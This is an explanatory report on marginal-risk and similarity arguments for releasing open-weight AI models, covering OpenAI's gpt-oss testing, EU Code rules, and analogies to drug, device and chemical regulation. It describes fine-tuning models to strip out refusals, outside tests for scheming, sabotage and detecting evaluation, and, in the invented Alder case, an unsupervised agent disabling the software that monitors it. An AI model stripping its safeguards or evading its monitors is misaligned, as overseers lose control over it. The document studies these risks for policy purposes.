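Suppose the developer in the virology example wants to publish its new model's parameters. Another company's open-weight model also scores 45%, so the developer argues that its own release will add nothing: anyone who wants that much help with virology can already download it. This is an argument about marginal risk, which is the difference a release makes:

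marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(world without it)

The comparison model can be any available model, even an unsafe one. If the chance of a man-made pandemic this decade is 10% with or without the release, the marginal risk is zero even though the total risk is dangerously high.

### How the argument began

The idea became prominent in 2024, when governments were debating whether to restrict open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found too little research to tell how much such models added to dangers like cyber-attacks and bioweapons. They also found that people who disagreed about misuse were often studying different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed a common procedure, whose six steps *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

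1. Specify the threat, such as a novice trying to grow a virus.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Analyse the existing defences, such as checks on orders for DNA.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release adds.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed marginal risk in a July 2024 report and advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet.

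In the second step of their 2024 procedure, Kapoor and colleagues imagine a world without open-weight models, so all the help that people get from such models counts as added risk. Developers now tend to compare a new release with the latest open-weight models, so only the improvement over those models counts. This makes it easier to argue that a release adds little to what is already available.

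### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI's case for releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is the best-documented use of the argument. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier developers had mostly measured how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of how a model will behave after someone retrains it, so to simulate an attacker, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to be as dangerous as possible.

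OpenAI imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of the training material was laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles.

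OpenAI tested the results directly and compared them with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss did as follows:

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
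| Tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work) | 80% | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests from SecureBio, averaged | Varies | About the same | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on the long questions but not on the next three tests. The public version scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. If OpenAI had compared only the public version, gpt-oss would have looked harmless on a test where it could beat the expert baseline after retraining.

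The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge as well. This one result deserves little weight, because the card covers the released version, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished one.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. The retrained gpt-oss scored 3 points lower than o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Other ways of drawing out gpt-oss's abilities added at most 4 points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but an intruder on a live system would probably get caught.

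OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which the company requires extra safeguards. It also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, and it ran them without a browser on most of the tests, so they probably scored lower than they could have. That would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added, which works against OpenAI's argument that the release added little.

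OpenAI at first compared its retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI found them competitive with its retrained model. This strengthened the case for release within a few weeks, although gpt-oss itself had become no safer.

The comparison did not replace any of OpenAI's direct evaluation of gpt-oss. OpenAI needed the direct tests to learn whether a retrained model could reach High, because Kimi K2's scores could not have shown this. A company that cites gpt-oss as a precedent for only comparing benchmark scores leaves out most of what OpenAI did.

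### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked most urgent. SecureBio also tested the model itself.

METR (2025) describes a narrow assignment. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the parameters. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

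The review still improved the evidence. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had outscored experts on the other three biology tests. If o3 stayed below High partly because of ProtocolQA, that test had to be sound. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added training data similar to the test to check that gpt-oss wasn't failing only for lack of practice.

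OpenAI didn't give METR a clear account of what counts as High. It said it had fixed thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss was close to other models, but they have to trust OpenAI on the more important claim that all of them were below the danger level.

### A later release that relied on comparison

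Thinking Machines, an American AI company, gave more weight to comparison with available models when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, three outside groups tested them. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models detected they were being tested. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. Thinking Machines also adversarially fine-tuned versions of both models because it doesn't consider refusals a lasting safeguard once people can download a model.

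The testers found no capabilities in Inkling that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where safeguards were relevant, they did not find that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

Like OpenAI, the company used comparison to interpret direct tests. But its conclusion is only relative to existing models, whose safeguards may be so weak that a new model with no working safeguards would match them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

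### Why the exemption from security duties is sounder

The Code does not require protection for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption rests on a marginal-risk argument, which Samwald and colleagues apply to unauthorised access and release as well as to theft.

The inference behind the exemption needs fewer assumptions than a similarity claim does. A thief who steals a model's parameters gets a copy without the developer's filters, account bans or monitoring, and so does someone who downloads an open-weight model. Affordances and external safeguards are therefore about equal in the two cases, and the thief can train away refusals in either model. The models then differ mostly in capability, so a thief gains little by stealing one that is weaker than the open-weight model.

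Whether a model is safe to release depends on much more than what a thief could do with it. A proprietary model that is weaker than an available open-weight model may still reach a hundred million people who would never download model weights, deceive them more often than the open-weight model would, or have access to their email.

Even the security inference has a gap, because the Code doesn't explain how to decide that one model is inferior to another. When Amazon (2026) introduced its own open-weight model, Ergo, it published scores that show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

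| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | GPT-6 Astra (proprietary) | Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's unpublished coding tasks | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

OpenAI could use the first two rows alone to call Astra inferior to a downloadable model and stop guarding it, which would be absurd given that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. On a sensible reading, a model is inferior only if it is weaker at everything a thief might want it for. A biology model with poor general scores would then keep its protection if it were better at virology than any open-weight model.

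Attackers can also use stolen parameters to find tricks that work on the company's public version of the model. A different open-weight model would be less useful for this, which is a reason to keep some protection for a widely used model even after better ones become freely available.

### When a rival releases first

Some companies have written a version of the argument into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026.

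A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which has since been replaced, had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

These clauses concern safeguards and don't exempt a company from testing, because it has to know what its own model can do before it can tell whether a rival's is comparable. They do risk letting the least careful developer set the standard. OpenAI's last condition requires its safeguards to stay above that developer's, but if that developer has none, safeguards slightly better than nothing would be enough. The requirement about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

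How a company defines danger also determines whether a rival's release can change the answer. METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies quotes the definitions:

| Company | What the model's help is compared with |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, for High in biology | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, for its first threshold in this area | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |

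OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines are fixed, so a model that reaches the threshold still reaches it even after ten rivals have released something similar. Under Meta's wording, a model might stop being "uniquely" dangerous as soon as another company releases an equally dangerous one. A developer that wants to use marginal risk and still track total risk needs a fixed baseline as well as one that changes with other companies' releases, as OpenAI had for gpt-oss.

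### Small additions can become a large one

If every developer compares its model with the best one already released, risk can keep rising even though each release seems to add little. Suppose 5% of novices who try a dangerous procedure with help from today's open-weight models succeed. Over the next two years, five companies each publish two models, and each model raises that rate by one percentage point. The companies could truthfully describe each increase as small, but the success rate would have tripled to 15%.

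Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of open-weight releases should "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump. A company can stop its own models from drifting by comparing each with the last one it fully tested, but no single company controls a series of releases from many developers. The total risk can grow even if each company adds only a little.

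Timing creates a stranger version of the problem. Imagine that two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, and that either release would raise the novices' success rate from 5% to 15%. Each company reasons that the other will go ahead anyway, so its own release adds nothing:

- given the other release, each model adds 15% − 15% = 0 points
- together, the two models add 15% − 5% = 10 points

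Both calculations are correct, yet together the companies have caused a large increase that neither takes responsibility for. The argument is much weaker when it relies on a release that a rival is only expected to make, because both companies might have held back if they had talked to each other or a regulator had set a limit.

### Nobody may have tested the baseline

If a developer shows that its model is no worse than an open-weight one, it learns only as much about its model's safety as people know about the open-weight model's, which is often very little. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four evaluation practices suited to such models. One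 family met all four, and most met none.

A chain of comparisons could lead back to a model that no one examined properly. For example, model C might add little to B, and B little to A, but A's developer might have released it with only a page of coding scores. Government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models help fill this gap for a few well-known models.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss was based on "a moving target" and tied to internal frameworks. The first objection is a real problem for the comparison with rivals. It applies less to OpenAI's direct tests, although it is hard to be sure that the company's thresholds have not changed when it refuses to publish them.

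### Equal scores can still add risk

Two downloadable models with the same score may differ greatly in how many people can run them. According to the gpt-oss model card, the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes, including many ordinary laptops. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need a server with many chips. An attacker without money or technical skill might never get them working. Speed and price matter too, especially for cyber-attacks, where someone may want to run thousands of attempts at once.

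Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, but note that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they make things up. Made-up answers could make gpt-oss less useful to a novice than one would expect from its scores. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the larger gpt-oss model answered 78% of the questions wrongly without web search.

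A second model also gives an attacker a second opinion. If two models each answer 45% of virology questions correctly, and their successes are independent, at least one of them is right on

1 − 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 70%

of the questions. Real models overlap much more than this, and a novice can't always tell which answer is right. But a model that solves problems on which all the existing ones fail adds something, even if its total score is no higher than theirs.

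### Does withholding a model prevent any harm?

Supporters of open release reply that if an equally capable model is free to download, a company that withholds its own doesn't hinder attackers. It only deprives researchers, small businesses and people defending networks of a useful tool. They say withholding the model might make the company feel responsible without protecting anyone.

The argument that a release adds little is right when the existing model is equally capable at the dangerous task, just as easy to use, and permanently available. Only an open-weight model meets the last condition, because the developer of a proprietary model can add filters or withdraw it, as happened to Claude Fable 5. The fact that a competitor already sells access to a similar model is therefore a poor reason to publish parameters.

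The reply also fails for a model that is somewhat better than anything downloadable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the gap between proprietary and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. While the strongest cyber abilities are available only behind a company's safeguards, defenders with access can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same help. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a company had released an equally strong open-weight model that month, it could have said that the release added no new capability, but the release would have ended the defenders' head start.

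The argument that a release adds little is about whether to release a model, which is a separate question from whether to test it. Suppose the developer in the virology example is right that its 45% model adds nothing to the one already online. If the developer tests its model and finds that a novice can use it to grow a dangerous virus, people can probably do the same with the model they have already downloaded. Laboratories, companies that sell DNA and health authorities would want to know that, whether or not the developer releases its model.

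## How similarity has worked in place of tests for medicines, devices and chemicals

Regulators accepted similarity in place of new tests long before anyone proposed it for AI models. Makers of generic medicines don't have to repeat the original company's clinical trials, and most new medical devices in the United States reach the market because they resemble older ones. In the EU, chemical companies can use test results for one substance to fill gaps in the data on another. The practice has worked best for medicines. The record for devices is mixed, and the EU's chemicals regulator often rejects companies' arguments from similarity.

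### Generic medicines

A generic medicine must contain the same active ingredient as the original, in the same strength and form. It must also be bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the ingredient to the bloodstream at about the same rate and in about the same amount. According to Outsourced Pharma (2026), treating the two as interchangeable also requires that patients who follow the label can be expected to get the same benefit and face the same risks.

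A bioequivalence study is small and quick. *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for generic makers, describes the usual design. Healthy volunteers take one dose of each product on separate occasions, in random order, and researchers draw 12 to 18 blood samples per dose. They use the samples to calculate the drug's peak concentration and total exposure over time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the original's and calculate a 90% confidence interval for that ratio. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%.

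Suppose 24 volunteers take part, and one person's exposure to the same drug varies by about 20% from one occasion to the next:

| Generic's average exposure (original = 100%) | 90% confidence interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 105% | 95% to 116% | Passes |
| 115% | 104% to 127% | Fails |

The second generic fails even though its average is inside the limits. The comparison is a non-inferiority test run in both directions, because too much of a drug can do harm and too little may not work. A similarity claim about a dangerous capability needs to meet only the upper limit.

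A blood test can replace a trial on patients because the original company's trials already showed what a given exposure to the drug does to patients. Most tablets work by releasing a molecule into the blood, where its effect doesn't depend on which factory made it. Two products with the same ingredient can differ mainly in how they release it, which the blood test measures. To ensure similar safety and efficacy, regulators limit how much the blood results can differ, according to ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug rules.

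Regulators also look for conditions under which two products might differ. ICH prefers single doses on an empty stomach, because differences are usually clearest that way, but it wants a second study after a meal for complex formulations that food might affect. Alcohol can make some slow-release pills release their drug too fast, so FDA recommends laboratory tests of those pills in alcohol. Jailbreaking is the equivalent test for AI models, and a developer that compares two models only with their safeguards on has left it out.

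Makers of generic drugs have little room to choose a comparison that favors their product. The FDA picks the reference product. The company must submit every bioequivalence study it ran on the formulation, including the failed ones, and it can't drop a volunteer's results solely because they are statistical outliers. Each new generic is normally compared with the original drug rather than the previous generic, so small differences don't add up as they can when each AI model is compared with the one before it.

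### When the copy isn't identical

Biosimilars are a closer match for the AI case. They are near-copies of medicines, such as antibodies, that are made in living cells. These molecules are too large and variable to copy exactly. Makers have typically had to run a trial comparing the biosimilar's efficacy with the original's. In October 2025, FDA proposed to stop asking for these trials routinely. FDA's *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025) explains that laboratory comparisons of the two products generally detect differences better than an efficacy trial does.

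Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives three conditions for skipping the trial:

- both products are highly purified, come from cloned cells, and can be characterised well in the laboratory
- scientists generally understand how the original's measurable properties relate to its clinical effect, and can test for those properties
- a study of blood levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant

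Makers still have to check whether the product provokes an immune reaction. They may also need a trial if the drug acts locally, because blood levels are then a poor measure of its effect.

FDA made this change after a decade of comparing laboratory differences with their clinical consequences. A later draft would also cut some of the blood-level studies, which FDA estimates could save a developer about $20 million. Nobody has comparable results for AI models, which would come from putting the same pairs of models through both benchmarks and trials with human users.

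### Medical devices

Most medical devices enter the US market by the 510(k) route. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", an earlier device that was legally on sale, and usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The FDA clears more than 3,000 devices a year this way, according to RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals.

Congress created the system in 1976 and let devices already on sale serve as the first predicates. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which FDA commissioned, pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed whether those devices were safe or effective. Clearance therefore shows only that a device is as good as its predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device.

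The Code's clause for AI models from before July 2025 has much the same flaw, although other grounds for doubt can still disqualify a model.

Since 1990 FDA has been able to ask for clinical data when a device's new technology raises doubts. The Institute reported that about 15% of the submissions FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and FDA found 99.5% of those devices equivalent. A comparison that almost every device passes does little to screen devices, though makers may have submitted only good candidates.

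### The metal-on-metal hips

The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predicates in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and found 95 different devices. According to RAPS's summary of the study, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the line went back to three hips from before 1976, which makers had long since discontinued because patients so often needed a repeat operation.

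The FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant in 2008 because its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled a feature of some earlier device, although the ball was larger and no earlier device had combined all three. The Code does not allow developers to establish an AI model's similarity by matching different features to different earlier models in this way.

DePuy didn't have to run a clinical trial of its hip implant. Australia's national registry of joint replacements showed an unusually high rate of repeat operations after nine months, and the rate then rose much further. DePuy eventually recalled the implant voluntarily. At the time, a voluntary recall didn't stop a device from serving as a predicate. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required his staff to accept an eligible predicate unless FDA or a court had ordered it off the market.

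The company's own testing may also have been a problem. At a trial over the implants, a consultant testified that the hip had failed an internal safety test by shedding too much metal, and that the company "changed the protocol instead of fixing the flaw" (RAPS, 2013). A developer that sets its own margin for an AI model faces a similar temptation to revise it after seeing the scores.

### What the recall figures show

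One hip implant is too little evidence to judge the whole route. About 11% of the 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018 later had a serious or moderate recall, according to RAPS. Devices that go through full evaluation are recalled too. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reported that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices FDA approved over the past decade had serious recalls. These two figures don't show which route is safer, because high-risk devices can do more damage when they fail.

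The choice of predicate seems to matter a great deal. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, examined devices with Class I recalls, which FDA uses when a fault could well cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the team could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices that relied on such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Matching can't remove every difference between devices, so some of the increase may reflect riskier kinds of device.

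More surprisingly, another study found that devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. Perhaps years of use had already exposed the worst faults. This slightly favours using older AI models as references, provided that someone recorded what happened when people used them.

### The argument over reform

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route couldn't become a real safety check while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended that Congress replace the route. It found the available data too poor to support confident conclusions, but it saw no public-health crisis and did not suggest that cleared devices were generally unsafe. It also found that companies had good reason to prefer the route because it was much cheaper and faster than full approval.

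The FDA rejected the main recommendation. According to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*, Shuren said that the process should not be eliminated and that many of the Institute's findings matched changes already under way. The industry's trade group agreed with him, and some members of Congress also objected. William Vodra, who sat on the Institute's panel, replied that nobody had to shut the system down immediately, but that he didn't expect the country to be content in 2046 with "waiving safety because a device showed equivalence to another item".

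FDA kept the route but changed it. In 2016 it began to require full approval for metal-on-metal hips. In 2019 it opened a version of the route that lets makers of some well-understood devices meet performance criteria set by FDA instead of testing against a predicate. In draft guidance from 2023, it advised makers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or known, unfixed safety problems. FDA also told The Hill that it acts against devices that rely on a recalled predicate and still have the problem that caused the recall.

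### Chemicals

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it and submit data on its hazards. Many of the tests that produce this data use animals, and the law treats new tests on vertebrates as a last resort. Companies can therefore use read-across, in which they predict a property of one substance from tests on a similar one.

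To make a good case for read-across, a company has to explain why the prediction should hold. For example, the body may quickly break an untested substance down into a compound that toxicologists have already studied. The company would need to show how quickly this happens and that any other breakdown products are harmless. It also has to make the case separately for each property, because two substances may irritate the skin equally but have different effects on a developing fetus.

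The European Chemicals Agency, which assesses these arguments, commonly rejects them because:

- the company relies on similar structure without explaining why the substances should have the same effect
- it hasn't described the impurities in one of the substances
- no test on both substances shows that they behave alike in the body
- the original study was unreliable, or too short for the property in question

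Similar chemical structure can be a badly misleading guide to safety. The body turns hexane, a solvent, into a compound that damages the nerves. It does this far less with pentane, which has one fewer carbon atom, and heptane, which has one more. Someone who knew only about pentane and heptane might wrongly expect hexane to be no worse than either. Equal benchmark scores are weaker evidence than similar structural formulas, since chemists at least know what each substance is made of.

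### Conditions for valid substitution

Similarity has worked well in place of testing when six conditions held. Generic medicines meet nearly all of them. Most failures of the 510(k) route for devices and of read-across for chemicals happened because one of the conditions was missing.

| Condition | Generic medicines | 510(k) devices | AI models under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known mechanism | The same molecule acts through the blood | Often inferred from a similar design | Nobody can derive a model's dangers from its design |
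| Measurement tied to the harm | Exposure, which trials have linked to effects | Varies with the device | Scores, only loosely linked to real harm |
| Margin fixed by the regulator | 80% to 125% | No general margin | The developer chooses |
| Reference that was itself tested | Yes, in clinical trials | Not the original pre-1976 devices | Not always by outsiders |
| Limits on chains | Normally compared with the original | None | Disputed |
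| Monitoring afterwards | Reports of side effects | Recalls and reports, with patchy data | Required, but hard for downloaded copies |

The AI Office could meet several of these conditions itself by publishing a margin for each benchmark, ruling out chains, and requiring that outsiders have tested the reference model. The conditions in the first two rows are harder to meet because they depend on scientific knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and without it any margin is partly a guess.

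### What AI writers take from other industries

Soder and Oueslati compared AI models with syringes and boilers, but they think the EU's Digital Services Act is a better parallel. It requires very large online platforms to have outside audits every year, even though the technology is sensitive and the market for auditors is young. The industry cited both among its reasons for resisting outside tests of AI models.

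EU device law also accepts similarity, so the device comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The maker of a high-risk device can sometimes rely on clinical data from an equivalent one. If another company makes the equivalent device, the two companies need a contract that gives the first continuing access to the device's full technical documentation, and the original clinical evaluation must have met the EU's current rules. Similar rules for AI would stop a start-up from citing a competitor's model based on published scores alone, and would close the Code's route for older models that never had a full assessment.

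### Whether AI models can be compared at all

Applied Radiology's *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, which is about software that reads medical scans, raises a more basic objection. It argues that two AI systems trained on different data can never be identical and will almost never share the same structure, parameters or performance. On that view, "substantially equivalent" has no clear meaning for AI. Generative models, which write text or produce images, may be harder still to compare. FDA distinguishes them from earlier medical AI, which it says people generally consider reproducible even when they can't fully explain it.

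If the objection is that the models aren't identical, it would also rule out biosimilars, which aren't identical to their originals. A model version's composition is stable in the sense that a developer can copy its parameter file exactly, which no maker of antibodies can do with a batch of cells. But while a chemist can often explain why a change to a molecule matters, a developer comparing two files of a trillion numbers can't yet tell from them which model would be more help to someone growing a virus.

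Regulators could gather some of that knowledge the way the FDA did for biosimilars. For a few years, they would require both the benchmark comparison and the direct evaluation and record how often the two disagreed. They could then drop the direct evaluation for any risk where disagreements were rare and minor.

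## Writing, checking and withdrawing a similarity claim

No regulator has such a record for AI models yet, so the reliability of a similarity claim depends on the developer's argument and how well it is checked. A company that has signed the Code makes this argument in its Model Report.

### What the developer has to write down

If the developer in the virology example skips the outside evaluation, Samwald and colleagues require its report to justify that. Several parts of the report matter here:

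| What the report must contain | Rule | What the developer might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How last year's model meets each criterion for a safe reference model | Measure 7.3 | When it went on sale, what staff know about it, and where they looked for reasons to doubt it |
| How this year's model meets each criterion for a similarly safe or safer model | Measure 7.3 | The scenarios, both scores of 45%, and a list of known differences |
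| Why no outside evaluator took part | Measure 7.4 | That the model is similarly safe, or that a search for evaluators failed |
| Why the risk is acceptable, with safety margins | Measure 7.2 | How the in-house tests support the comparison |
| Foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail | Measure 7.2 | For example, a study showing that last year's model helps novices |

Each of the two models must meet three criteria for each risk, so a claim about two risks needs twelve justifications. The Code sets no format or minimum length for them. A developer could write one sentence for each, such as "there are no known differences", and say it had complied, but a reviewer would learn very little from that.

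Measure 7.4 has a gap because it requires an explanation only if no independent outside evaluator took part. On a literal reading, a developer that hired outsiders to test for cyber-attack risks but not biological risks wouldn't have to explain the missing biology evaluation there. The developer would still have to justify the similarity claim under Measure 7.3, so the AI Office should be able to work out what happened.

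The developer must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and be able to show the Office its key decisions on request. For a similarity claim, the most useful records are dated and show when staff chose the margin and which benchmarks they considered but didn't use.

### METR's template

A company that doesn't want to start from a blank page can copy METR's example framework, which is in the public domain. Its section on similar models follows the Code closely. The imaginary company may cut back outside evaluation, monitoring and reporting for a risk on which its model qualifies, but it promises to keep some checks:

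- full assessments of any risk on which the model doesn't qualify
- lighter evaluations to confirm that the model remains "within established bounds"
- monitoring for unexpected capabilities or behaviour
- a fresh decision if new information emerges

In the August 2025 version, METR listed the lighter evaluations among the things the company "may" do, but in the November version it moved them to the list of things the company will still do. The draft also suggests running lighter evaluations after each round of post-training and before a model gets new tools, so a model that qualified when it was a plain chatbot would be checked again before it got a web browser.

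The draft treats access to a model's weights and training details as sufficient visibility, but the Code presumes visibility only when the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment. A company that copied the draft's wording could therefore claim more than the Code allows.

METR wrote the draft framework for a company trying to satisfy European and Californian rules, and says the draft may not fully comply with them. METR also says it doesn't believe the draft is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The section on similar models is therefore not evidence that METR supports the exemption.

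METR's earlier template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers well behind the leaders. A developer using it treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk only if the model scores below fixed limits on general benchmarks, scores far below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on tests of dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the developer begins more thorough evaluations. The template sets the limits low because it considers simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. Under the Code, by contrast, a new model may score as high as its reference.

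### An invented case: Alder and Birch

The company, models and results in this case are invented. Alder is a European company with 40 staff. It takes Birch, an open-weight model that another company released in the EU in April 2025, and trains it further to maintain business software. The resulting model, Alder-1, can work for hours without supervision. Alder has signed the Code, plans to publish Alder-1's parameters in March 2027, and would like to avoid paying for outside evaluations.

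Alder first has to find out whether the rules for models with systemic risk apply to it at all. Under the European Commission's guideline, they generally apply only if Alder's training took more than a third as much computation as Birch's. Birch took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk:

one third of Birch's training = 4.0 × 10^24 operations

Alder's training = 4.5 × 10^24 operations

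Alder is just over the limit. If Birch's maker had never disclosed its figure and Alder's maker couldn't estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to the law firm Freshfields. Alder would exceed that limit too.

Few small companies will reach the guideline's limit. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs €3.75 an hour to rent, Alder's training would cost about €12 million. The limit depends only on the amount of training, not its subject, so a company that spent €50,000 on making Birch better at virology would stay far below it. The guideline isn't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

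Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. It can argue in the notification that its model doesn't match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. This could be a better option than a similarity claim, because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, and a model built on Birch may be well behind by 2027. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties no longer apply. But Alder can't rely on its safeguards in this argument, and the duties continue while the Commission decides.

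Alder doesn't attempt a similarity claim for cyber-attacks, since months of training on software have obviously made its model better at finding flaws in it. It considers the exemption for two other risks:

| Condition | Biological risk | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference status | Birch is old enough, and Alder finds no serious incidents | The same |
| Visibility | Good enough to argue for | Poor, because nobody has published how Birch behaves as an agent |
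| Scenarios | No new ones | An unsupervised agent could disable the software that monitors it |
| Scores | Slightly lower on every test | Equal on written questions, which don't test long tasks |
| Known differences | None likely to raise the risk | New training, more tools and less supervision |
| Claim | Defensible | Fails |

### Why the biology claim is defensible

Alder has Birch's parameters but doesn't know exactly what Birch was trained on, so the Code doesn't presume that Alder has enough visibility into the model. Alder argues that it does. It has trained a copy of Birch not to refuse, researchers have studied the model for almost two years, and a government institute found in 2025 that Birch gave novices little help in a laboratory, even without its refusals. The institute's finding is the most important evidence in the claim, because without it Birch would qualify mainly on its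 age.

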